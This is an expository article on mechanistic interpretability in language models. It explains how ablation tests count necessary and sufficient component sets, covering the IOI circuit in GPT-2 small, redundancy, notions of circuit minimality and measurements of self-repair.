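# Necessary and sufficient component sets in language models with self-repair and redundancy

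## Components, ablation and two ways to count what a behavior needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Researchers studying language models usually take one narrow behavior at a time, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence, and ask which parts of the model produce it. They either remove a part and see whether the behavior fails, in which case the part is necessary, or remove everything except a chosen set of parts and see whether the behavior survives, in which case the set is sufficient. Each test gives a count of parts, and the two counts often differ for the same behavior in the same model. One cause is redundancy, where a model has several sets of parts that can each support the behavior. Another is self-repair, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed in *The Hydra Effect* when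 a later layer made up part of the loss from a layer they had switched off.

### How a transformer reaches its prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as the possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model gives "Mary" a high logit and "John" a lower one.

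Almost all current language models are transformers, and a transformer arrives at its scores by addition. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019). The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several attention heads, which work side by side, followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the vector at each position as a running sum, which they call the residual stream. Every head and every MLP layer takes the current sum as its input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. For one token position,

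z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the stream after layer l, a_l is the summed output of that layer's heads, and m_l is the output of its MLP layer. After the last layer the model rescales the stream and multiplies it by a matrix (the unembedding) that converts it into one logit per vocabulary token.

An attention head moves information from one token to another. At each position, it compares a query vector computed there with key vectors computed at the current token and every earlier one. These comparisons set a weight for each token, and the head copies information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. A head "attends to" a token when that token's weight is large. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small, and each neuron computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number.

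Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the heads and MLP layers. Up to the final rescaling, a researcher can calculate how much each head or MLP layer contributed to "Mary". A head's output also stays in the stream for every later layer to use, unless another component cancels it. Removing a head therefore removes one term from the sum and changes the input to every later layer.

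### Components, circuits and ablation

A component is any part of the model that a researcher can remove or keep on its own. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model, so a component count means little unless the unit is stated. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, divided the same group of models in two ways. Counting heads and whole MLP layers gave between 234 and 1,188 components per model, while counting individual MLP neurons gave between 229,376 and 350,208. Researchers can also count edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, finds 2,041 candidate edges in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

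A circuit is a set of components claimed to carry out one behavior. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) put this claim in a form that an experiment can test. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are its components, and the circuit as a subgraph. They run the circuit by knocking out every node outside it and reading the resulting logits.

Ablating, or knocking out, a component means replacing its output with something else, because the later layers still need a vector of the right size as input, as Oskin (2026) points out in *Through the Looking Glass*. There are three usual replacements. Zero ablation uses zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different input.

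To see how the three ablations differ, suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of every first name on every prompt, and another 2 to the name it copies. On the prompt about Mary and John it copies "Mary", so it adds 5 to "Mary" and 3 to "John". Zero ablation reduces both contributions to 0. Mean ablation over prompts with 100 equally common names leaves about 3 for both, because the extra 2 points average out to 0.02 per name. Resample ablation with a prompt on which the head copied "Alice" leaves 3 for "Mary" and "John" and 5 for "Alice". All three remove the head's preference for Mary over John, but only zero ablation also removes its constant boost to first names.

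*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same point more generally by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Whether to remove the average depends on the question being asked. Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary value and that later layers may rely on a component's average output as a fixed offset, so zeroing it can do damage unrelated to the behavior. Senthil Kumar prefers resampling because zeroing a component can push the model into internal states that no real text produces, and a drop in performance might then come from the unusual state. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation because it is the harshest removal available, and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal.

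The information that mean and resample ablation remove depends on the reference inputs. Wang and colleagues average over sentences built like the Mary and John one but with three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob … Charlie". If they had averaged over sentences in which one name occurs twice, all the reference sentences would have shared the fact that a name repeats, so the average would have preserved it, and the model needs that fact to find the answer. Wang and colleagues average separately within each sentence pattern, so that a token keeps its grammatical role. Resampling is also noisy, because a single replacement input may have unusual features. McGrath and colleagues draw replacements from 15 other prompts and average the effects.

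### The logit difference

To say that a behavior "fails", researchers need a measure of it. The usual one for a task with a right answer and an obvious wrong one is the logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, write as

LD(r, r′) = Logit(r) − Logit(r′)

with r the right answer and r′ the chosen wrong one. For the example sentence it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The formula for softmax gives it a direct meaning: the model rates "Mary" *e*^LD times as probable as "John". At a difference of 0 the two are equally likely, at 2 "Mary" is about 7.4 times as likely, and below 0 the model prefers the wrong name.

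The logit difference has two advantages for attributing a behavior to components. It cancels anything that raises both names equally, such as the constant 3 points from the invented head, so it isolates the choice between them. It is also roughly additive, like the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability of the answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have contributed. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

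The logit difference can grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, even if the right answer's logit didn't rise, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. It also ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a damaged model that ranks "the" far above both names can still have a large logit difference between Mary and John.

### Does it break without this part? Does it work with only these parts?

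Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" and is small enough to run both tests on by hand. Only two components affect the output. A head in the first layer copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize".

One way to count the components a behavior needs is to remove them one at a time and see which removals break it. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron receives "Peace" without "Nobel" and "Prize" loses its support. Ablating the neuron also removes that support, while ablating any other component changes nothing. The head and the neuron are therefore individually necessary, because removing either one alone breaks the behavior. The other way is to test whether the behavior works with only a given set of components. If the researcher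 leaves the word vectors in place and ablates every component except the head and the neuron, "Prize" is still the top prediction, so the pair is a sufficient set. Both tests give a count of two here.

If a second head copies "Nobel" in the same way, and either copy is enough for the neuron, ablating one head has no effect because the other still delivers the word. The number of individually necessary components falls to one, the neuron. The smallest sufficient set still has two members, because the neuron cannot produce "Prize" without one of the heads. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) state generally that a circuit is sufficient but not necessary when it does a job redundantly, and necessary but not sufficient when it does one indispensable step of a job.

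A common experiment that Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising resembles the second test but measures something different. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, say two random words, and pastes in the output that one component had on "Nobel Peace". Pasting in the neuron's output alone restores "Prize", but the neuron computed that output while the head was intact, so it already includes the head's contribution. In the keep-only test, the neuron has to compute its output from whatever the ablated network supplies, and it fails without a head. A single component's output can therefore be enough to restore a behavior even when that component cannot produce the behavior without others.

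### Why researchers want the number

The count indicates how long an explanation of the behavior has to be, because the explanation must state what each component does and how it connects to the others. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) formalizes this by defining the description length of an explanation as the length needed to describe how the parts fit together plus the length needed to interpret each part. It proves that this total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible explanation.

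The difficulty of checking an explanation also grows with its size, much faster than the difficulty of reading it. To prove that no smaller circuit would be enough, a researcher has to test every subset of the circuit. Senthil Kumar calculates that a circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs of edges, which a computer can test, while a circuit of 400 edges has 2^400 subsets, too many to test.

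Some researchers use circuit size as their main measure of interpretability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) score a model by the average number of edges in its circuits for 20 small programming tasks. They call size only a proxy, and for three of the tasks they spent about a day per circuit working out by hand what the parts did. Size can mislead because an MLP layer counts as one component whether its 3,072 neurons do something simple or something nobody can describe. The count also depends on how much of the behavior the circuit must preserve. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 80 percent of the performance from 1 percent of the components than by 90 percent from 10 percent, and they suggest treating size and performance as a trade-off.

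### The running example: indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model belongs to the task of the Mary and John sentence. Wang and colleagues call it indirect object identification, or IOI. The sentence names two people, then repeats one of them as the giver of something, and the model has to supply the other, the receiver. The researchers generated their test sentences from 15 templates and 100 English first names, with the two names in either order. They chose the task because it is a real piece of language use and because a short procedure solves it:

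1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They studied GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads (12 layers of 12), and sorted the heads they found into seven classes. The numbers in the table come from the first version of the paper.

| Class | Heads | What the heads do in the example sentence |
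|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Previous-token | 2 | At "went", the token after the first "John", copy information about "John" from one step back |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went", using the mark that the previous-token heads left there, and so signal the repeat by another route |
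| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and alter the queries of the name movers, so that these give "John" less weight |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Do little of this work in the intact model, and help to supply the name once the name movers are ablated |

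The duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name mover heads carry out the three steps of the procedure. The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative name movers hedge the prediction, which would limit the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong. The heads in the last row matter most for the difference between the two tests, because ablating them in an otherwise intact model reveals little about their role.

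The classes add up to 26 heads, while the abstract of the conference version of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28. The 26 include three heads (one duplicate-token, two induction) that Wang and colleagues call "fuzzy" because their attention is blurred. They keep each head only at the token position where it performs its function, so the circuit contains 18 percent of the model's heads but 1.1 percent of its pairs of head and position. Neither figure includes any MLP layers. Wang and colleagues concentrated on heads, since only heads move information between tokens, and left every MLP layer running when they tested the circuit.

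## Why one network gives several different counts

When a second head copied "Nobel" as well as the first, the number of individually necessary components fell to one, but the smallest sufficient set still had two members. This result depends only on which combinations of components are enough for the behavior, not on language or attention, and in a small network a researcher can list them all.

The counterpart of a sufficient set is a blocking set, a set of components whose joint ablation breaks the behavior. A sufficient or blocking set is minimal if no smaller set inside it has the same property. A minimal set isn't always the smallest one, since the same network can have one minimal sufficient set of two components and another of twenty.

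### A part with a backup

U is the neuron in the Nobel example, and P and B are the primary and backup heads. The behavior works if U works and at least one of P and B works. Each component can either work or not, so there are eight combinations.

| Kept | Ablated | Does the behavior work? |
|---|---|---|
| U, P, B | none | yes |
| U, P | B | yes |
| U, B | P | yes |
| P, B | U | no |
| U | P, B | no |
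| P | U, B | no |
| B | U, P | no |
| none | U, P, B | no |

Each row tests both the kept set and the ablated set. In the three rows that ablate a single component, only ablating U breaks the behavior, so one component is individually necessary. The rows marked "yes" give the sufficient sets. {U, P, B} is not minimal because it remains sufficient without P or without B, so there are two minimal sufficient sets, {U, P} and {U, B}. Together they contain all three components, so three components appear in some minimal sufficient set. The rows marked "no" list the blocking sets in their middle column, and the minimal ones are {U} and {P, B}.

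One, two and three are all correct counts of the components this behavior needs, depending on whether we count those the network cannot do without, the fewest that are enough, or all those that belong to at least one sufficient set with no unneeded members. The literature on explaining classifiers has names for the first and last of these, applied to input features. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set and relevant if it belongs to at least one. In one of its examples, which has the same structure as ours, a prediction is settled once features 1 and 3 have their given values, or once features 1 and 4 do. In these terms, U is necessary, and U, P and B are all relevant.

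The eight rows don't show why B can stand in for P. B might be active all the time, so that the neuron always receives two copies of the word, or it might stay inactive until P is removed. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describe a toy network of the second kind, in which one node normally inhibits its substitute, which takes over when a researcher ablates the inhibitor. Only this second kind of network has self-repair, but both kinds produce the same table of passes and failures. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether B's output changes when P is removed.

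### Ten equal contributions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, would call the choice between P and B an OR gate, which they distinguish from an ADDER gate, where contributions sum. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the logit difference, nothing else contributes, and the behavior works if the logit difference is at least 6.

The intact model scores 10. Ablating any one component leaves 9, so none is individually necessary. Any six components are sufficient and no five are, so there are 10!/(6! × 4!) = 210 minimal sufficient sets. Breaking the behavior means lowering the score to 5, which requires removing five components, and any five will do (252 ways). Each component belongs to 126 of the 210 minimal sufficient sets. The count is therefore zero for individually necessary components, six for the size of a minimal sufficient set,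 and ten for components that belong to at least one such set.

This example has plenty of redundancy but no self-repair. If a researcher ablates four components, the remaining six each still add exactly 1. The behavior survives because the intact model scored four points above the test's threshold. Survival alone is therefore not evidence that another component compensated. The logit difference is more informative than a pass-or-fail result, because it drops by 1 with each ablation here, whereas losing P in the first example need not lower it at all.

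The threshold of 6 was an arbitrary choice, and the counts follow it.

| Logit difference required | Individually necessary | Size of smallest sufficient set | Number of such sets | Size of smallest blocking set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 210 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

With ten equal components, the sizes of the smallest sufficient set and the smallest blocking set always add up to 11. In the same network, the behavior looks compact and very hard to break under a lenient threshold, and spread out and fragile under a strict one. The number of individually necessary components is zero for thresholds up to 9 and ten at a threshold of 10.

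Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study the amount of slack in its own right. Their "circuit robustness" question is whether the output survives the ablation of any k members of a given set. At the threshold of 6, the ten components are robust up to k = 4. In the first example, the full network is not robust even at k = 1, because the ablated component might be U, but the pair {P, B} is robust at k = 1.

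### The components that all sufficient sets share

In both examples, the behavior is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use this property as the basis of their method for finding circuits with mathematical guarantees. Monotonicity also determines how the counts relate to one another.

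Under monotonicity, a component is individually necessary exactly when every sufficient set contains it. Let M be the set of all components and i any one of them.

- If i is individually necessary, then M without i is insufficient. Any set that lacks i lies inside M without i. If such a set were sufficient, adding components to it until it became M without i would keep it sufficient, which is a contradiction. So every sufficient set contains i.
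- If every sufficient set contains i, then M without i is insufficient, because it lacks i. So i is individually necessary.

Huang and colleagues use the same argument for input features, where it means that a single test decides whether a feature is necessary.

Now let N be the set of all individually necessary components. N is sufficient exactly when the network has only one minimal sufficient set. If N is sufficient, any other sufficient set contains N plus at least one component it could drop, so N is the only minimal one. Conversely, suppose there is only one minimal sufficient set. Removing spare components from any sufficient set eventually leaves a minimal one, which must be that set, so every sufficient set contains it. All its members are therefore individually necessary, so N contains them and is sufficient.

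In the first example, the minimal sufficient sets {U, P} and {U, B} share only U, and U alone does not produce the behavior. In the second example, the 210 minimal sufficient sets have no component in common. For any monotonic behavior, the number of individually necessary components is at most the size of the smallest sufficient set, which is at most the number of components that belong to at least one minimal sufficient set. These three counts are equal if there is only one minimal sufficient set and all different if there are several. Any difference between them therefore proves redundancy for a monotonic behavior.

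*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) identifies a condition under which the gap cannot arise in the related problem of finding which input fields of a fixed system can be removed while the remaining fields still determine its decision. If every combination of field values can occur, there is exactly one minimal set, and it consists of the individually necessary fields. There can be several minimal sets only if some combinations never occur. For example, suppose two fields always agree, so that only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, and these require different decisions. Either field alone then determines the decision, so neither is necessary. Two heads that copy the same word from the same text are in a similar position, since no input makes them disagree.

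### Every sufficient set hits every blocking set

One set hits another if they share at least one component. Under monotonicity, a set is sufficient exactly when it hits every blocking set. If a set S misses some blocking set, then S lies within the components that remain after a researcher ablates that blocking set. Those components are insufficient, so by monotonicity S is insufficient too. If S hits every blocking set, then the components outside S are not a blocking set, because S does not hit them. The behavior therefore survives when a researcher ablates everything outside S, so S is sufficient. By the same reasoning with the roles exchanged, a set is blocking exactly when it hits every sufficient set.

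Hadad and colleagues state that the smallest set that hits every blocking set is a smallest sufficient set, and that the smallest set that hits every sufficient set is a smallest blocking set. In the first example, the minimal blocking sets are {U} and {P, B}. A set that hits both must contain U and either P or B, so the smallest such sets are {U, P} and {U, B}, the two minimal sufficient sets from the table. U alone hits both of these sufficient sets, so the smallest blocking set has one member. The pair {P, B} also hits both and needs both its members to do so, which makes it the other minimal blocking set. In the second example, no set of five can hit every blocking set, because the other five components form a blocking set. A set of six leaves only four components outside, too few to form a blocking set, so it hits every one.

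This relation was known before it was applied to circuits. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives it for input features, where a "why" explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction and a "why not" explanation is a minimal set whose change could alter it. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the idea to earlier work by Reiter and adds that a feature belongs to some "why" explanation exactly when it belongs to some "why not" explanation. For components, this means that combining all the sets of one kind gives the same components as combining all the sets of the other. {U} and {P, B} together contain all three components, as do {U, P} and {U, B}.

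Researchers can use ablations to find a lower bound on the size of a circuit. Any sufficient set must include at least one component from every blocking set, so the size of the smallest set that does this for the blocking sets found so far is a lower bound on the size of every sufficient set. Hadad and colleagues use this in a search that ablates single components, then pairs, then triples, skipping any group that contains a blocking set already found. After each round, they compute the smallest set that includes a component from every blocking set found so far and test whether it is sufficient.

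In the first example, the first round finds the blocking set {U}. U alone fails the test, so the search tries the only remaining pair, {P, B}, which is also blocking. The smallest sets that hit both blocking sets are {U, P} and {U, B}. The search tests one of these, which passes, and ends with a proof that no single component is enough. In the second example, the first four rounds perform 385 ablations without finding a blocking set, so the lower bound stays at zero until the fifth round, which needs up to 252 more. This kind of search finds a backup pair quickly, but it cannot detect redundancy spread evenly over many components until enough of them are removed at once.

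A procedure that needs fewer tests goes through the components once and deletes each one if the remaining set is still sufficient. On the ten components, it runs ten tests, deletes the first four components and keeps the other six. Six is the right size, but which six it keeps depends on the order in which it tries them. On the first example, the procedure returns {U, P} if it tries B before P and {U, B} if it tries P first.

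### When adding a component does harm

These results fail if some component works against the behavior. Language models do contain such components, including the negative name mover heads of the IOI circuit. Suppose A adds 4 to the logit difference, D adds 3, N subtracts 3, and the behavior requires a difference of at least 3.

| Kept | Logit difference | Does the behavior work? |
|---|---|---|
| A, D, N | 4 | yes |
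| A, D | 7 | yes |
| A, N | 1 | no |
| D, N | 0 | no |
| A | 4 | yes |
| D | 3 | yes |
| N | −3 | no |
| none | 0 | no |

A is sufficient alone, but {A, N} is not, so the behavior is not monotonic. Removing either A or D from the full model breaks the behavior, so both are individually necessary, even though the smallest sufficient set has only one member. If the behavior were monotonic, the individually necessary components would be exactly those shared by all sufficient sets, so they could not outnumber the members of the smallest one. Here there are two necessary components, and the sufficient sets {A} and {D} have no components in common.

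The lower bound fails too. Ablating A breaks the behavior, but ablating A and N together does not, because D alone is sufficient. Removing a group of components can therefore preserve the behavior even when removing one of its members alone breaks it. The removals that break the full model are {A}, {D}, {A, D} and all three components. The smallest set that shares a member with each of these four is {A, D}, so the method would imply that every sufficient set has at least two members, although A is sufficient alone.

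The counts differ even more under a different definition of "works." Researchers often check whether a circuit's score is close to the full model's, which penalizes scores that are too high as well as too low. If the score has to stay within 1 point of the full model's 4, then {A, D} fails with a score of 7, and N becomes individually necessary along with A and D. The removal test now gives a count of three, while A alone still passes with a score of exactly 4.

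Niels and Iván give a stronger example of the same effect. In their network, one node does the whole task, a second always outputs −1, a third always outputs +1, and a final node sums the three outputs. The constants cancel, so the first node is sufficient alone. But ablating any one of the three gives a wrong sum, so all three are individually necessary. If the two constant nodes are instead treated as a single component, that component always outputs zero and removing it changes nothing. The number of individually necessary components falls from three to one, although the computation is the same.

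### Four meanings of "minimal circuit"

Once one removal can undo the damage of another, testing the members of a circuit one at a time no longer shows that the circuit is as small as it could be. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four standards, the weakest of which, quasi-minimality, comes from Adolfi and colleagues. They illustrate all four on one network with two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six nodes:

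- v1 outputs x2
- v2 and v3 both output x1
- v4 and v5 both output x1 XOR x2
- v6 outputs x2 XOR x2, which is always 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1, so two equal inputs cancel. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. The copies from v2 and v3 cancel, as do those from v4 and v5, leaving x2. A circuit is sufficient if the XOR of its nodes equals x2 for all four possible inputs.

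| Standard | What it requires of a sufficient circuit | Example in the paper | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular member breaks it | v1, v2, v3, v4, v5 | 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single member breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of members, small or large, breaks it | v2, v4 | 2 |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit anywhere in the network has fewer members | v1 | 1 |

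The three-node circuit {v1, v2, v3} shows how local minimality can mislead. Removing any one node breaks it, but removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is enough. Nothing can be removed from the pair {v2, v4}, because v2 alone gives x1 and v4 alone gives x1 XOR x2. The pair is still twice the size of {v1}, which produces the same output by a different route.

The five-node circuit is a poor example for its row because it also meets the stricter local standard, under which removing any single node breaks the circuit. Its output becomes 0 without v1, x1 XOR x2 without v2 or v3, and x1 without v4 or v5. The circuit that is only quasi-minimal is the whole six-node network, because removing v6 does not break it.

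The counts also disagree more for this network than for any other so far. Five of its six nodes are individually necessary, and one node is sufficient alone. The five minimal sufficient sets are {v1} and the four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5, and no node belongs to all of them. Ablating v1 breaks the full network, but ablating v2 and v4 as well repairs it, because v3 and v5 then yield x2.

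For a monotonic behavior, local and subset minimality are equivalent. If a circuit contained a smaller sufficient set, a researcher could remove a component outside that set, and by monotonicity the rest would still be sufficient, so the circuit would not be locally minimal. Hadad and colleagues show that in this case a single pass of deletions produces a subset-minimal circuit. Their guarantees are weaker without monotonicity. A binary search that removes components in large blocks finds a quasi-minimal circuit, and repeating the deletion passes until no more components can be removed finds a locally minimal one.

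For the 156 heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, a binary search takes about 8 tests and a single pass takes 156, while repeated passes could take about 12,000 in the worst case. Finding the smallest circuit is harder. Adolfi and colleagues prove that for multilayer perceptrons, deciding whether there is a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete even for a single input. Every known method for such problems relies on a search that can grow exponentially with the network. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and they rule out efficient approximation as well. Listing the components that belong to some minimal set is no easier in general, since Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers. Adolfi and colleagues suspect that automated methods that delete one component at a time are mostly good at finding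 quasi-minimal circuits, which can include many components that do nothing.

### Testing the worst case

Hadad and colleagues recover monotonicity by calling a set sufficient only if the behavior survives every value that the ablated components' outputs can take within a range, rather than one fixed replacement value. Keeping a component fixes its output at the real value. If the range contains that value, adding a component to a sufficient set only removes cases from the test, so the larger set is also sufficient.

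When the test is applied to A, D and N, and each ablated output can lie anywhere between 0 and its real value, A alone now fails, because D might add nothing while N still subtracts 3, leaving a score of 1. {A, D} passes, because the score is 4 even if N subtracts its full 3 points. {A, D} is now the only minimal sufficient set, and its two members are the individually necessary components, so all the counts are two. The drawback is that a circuit has to withstand interference that a plain ablation would have removed.

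The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, the range must include the values that components take on the inputs under test, which a researcher can arrange. Second, every combination of individually possible component values must count as possible. This condition is stronger, because neurons in a real network respond to the same input and many combinations never occur.

They tried the method on a small classifier of handwritten digits with 34 neurons, using software that proves a property for every input in a region rather than for a sample. For each of 50 images, the circuit had to keep the logit of the correct digit within 2 of the full network's, for every slight change to the image and every value the ablated neurons could take across a slightly wider range of images. They searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gave a lower bound on circuit size. In some runs the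 single pass of deletions produced a circuit exactly as small as this bound, which proves that no smaller one exists. Some of the sets computed from the blocking sets also passed the test. The binary search was the fastest but left the largest circuits. The method has not reached language models because the verification software still handles transformers poorly.

The same classifier shows that the count also depends on the definition of "works" outside toy examples. Hadad and colleagues ran the single pass on groups of three images of one digit, using zero ablation and no worst case. When the circuit only had to preserve half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up, it kept an average of 5.2 of the 34 neurons. When it had to keep the correct digit's logit within 2 of the full network's, it kept 12.6. When all ten logits had to stay within 4, it kept 25.6.

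## Removing one component at a time, and what the rest of the model repairs

A language model has too many components for researchers to test every subset, as they can in a six-node network, so most studies of real behaviors start by removing one component at a time. The researcher ablates a component, runs the model on a set of prompts, records how far the score falls, and restores the component before ablating the next. For GPT-2 small, that means 156 ablations per prompt. Components whose removal lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold count as necessary.

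Removing components one at a time gives an accurate list of the important ones only if the damage from removing each component reflects its contribution when present. In language models the two can differ widely, because removing a component changes the input to later layers, which then compute something different.

### Direct effect and total effect

The final stream is a sum of outputs, so a researcher can also measure a component's contribution without removing anything. The researcher divides the component's output on a prompt by the factor that the final normalization applied there, then multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives the amount that the component itself added to each logit, which is its direct effect. In the matching causal definition from McGrath and colleagues, the direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when every other component keeps its value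 from the intact run. The total effect is the change when everything after the ablated component recomputes its output. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, the total effect of ablating a component was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also break later components that use its output.

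Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the discrepancy into a measurement:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the logit of the correct next token when a researcher ablates a head, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. After a resample ablation, the head's output is unrelated to the prompt, so its new direct effect is near zero and ΔDE is roughly minus the old one. For example, suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 when the head is ablated. The self-repair is Δlogit − ΔDE = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the part of the lost direct effect that the rest of the model compensated for.

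The table sets that head, A, beside two invented ones.

| Head | Direct effect in the intact model | Change in the logit after ablation | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 |

Head B adds little to the logit directly, but later components use its output and do worse without it, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. When head C is removed, later components overcorrect, compensating by more than the head contributed, and the prediction improves. Only B is necessary if the criterion is that removing a head lowers the logit by at least 0.3, whereas A and C are necessary if the criterion is a direct effect of at least 0.3.

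### The first measurements

McGrath and colleagues ran Chinchilla 7B on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token. They resample-ablated each of the 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers in turn, and each time recomputed the direct effect of every other layer. In one case, they ablated attention layer 18 and the contribution of attention layer 20 grew, while those of the other attention layers barely changed. Several late MLP layers also lowered the top token's logit less than they had before the ablation.

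The downstream response to ablating an attention layer was strongest at middle depths, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23, a linear fit between the ablated layer's direct effect and the downstream response explained 92 percent of the variance. This measures how predictable the response was across prompts, not how much of the loss it restored. At every layer past the thirteenth, the fitted response was smaller than the loss. Ablating the early layers did large damage even though their direct effects were close to zero.

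Removing a whole attention layer is a large change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time, in several model families, on ordinary text. For Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data, they used a million tokens of that data. Each head matters on few tokens, so they averaged its self-repair over the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers had positive self-repair, and on average the repair was partial.

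The averages hide wide variation between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the loss on an individual token had no clear relation to the head's direct effect on that token, and on some tokens the repair was far larger than the direct effect, as with head C. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single mechanism. Studies published between 2022 and 2025, including theirs, describe at least five contributions to it.

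### Later heads that take over

The backup name mover heads in the IOI circuit are the most literal example of repair. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined the weights connecting the name movers to later heads and found that the name movers' output reduces the attention backup heads pay to the name being copied. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it more strongly, which raises its logit. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the primary name movers raises one backup head's direct contribution from 0.07 to 0.21.

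It is less clear which signal the backup heads respond to. McDougall and colleagues removed the direction in the stream that raises the logit of "Mary" from the name movers' output as the later heads received it, and most backup heads behaved almost as before. In the Pythia models, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*) hid the whole output of the ablated heads from selected backup heads but left it in place for every other component. The backup heads' contributions stayed the same or fell slightly, whereas a full ablation had raised them. At least in those models, backup heads seem to respond to a wider change in the computation, not to the missing output alone.

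### Heads and neurons that subtract less

The negative name mover heads also contribute to repair, though they never supply the answer. McDougall and colleagues studied one of them, head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small, over ordinary text and describe its job as copy suppression, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they favor "love".
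2. The head attends from the current position back to the earlier occurrence of the predicted word.
3. The head lowers the logit of that word, which makes room for "war".

One attention head attends to earlier tokens that the model already predicts and lowers their logits. When researchers deleted everything else the head does, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions survived. In the IOI task, the head attends to "Mary" because the name movers predict "Mary", and it lowers that logit by less than the name movers raise it. Ablating the name movers removes the prediction that triggered the suppression, so the head subtracts less.

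McDougall and colleagues ablated the three name movers and recorded how much each later component's contribution to the logit difference changed. They divided each change by the sum of all the changes to get that component's share of the repair. The two negative heads accounted for 39 percent.

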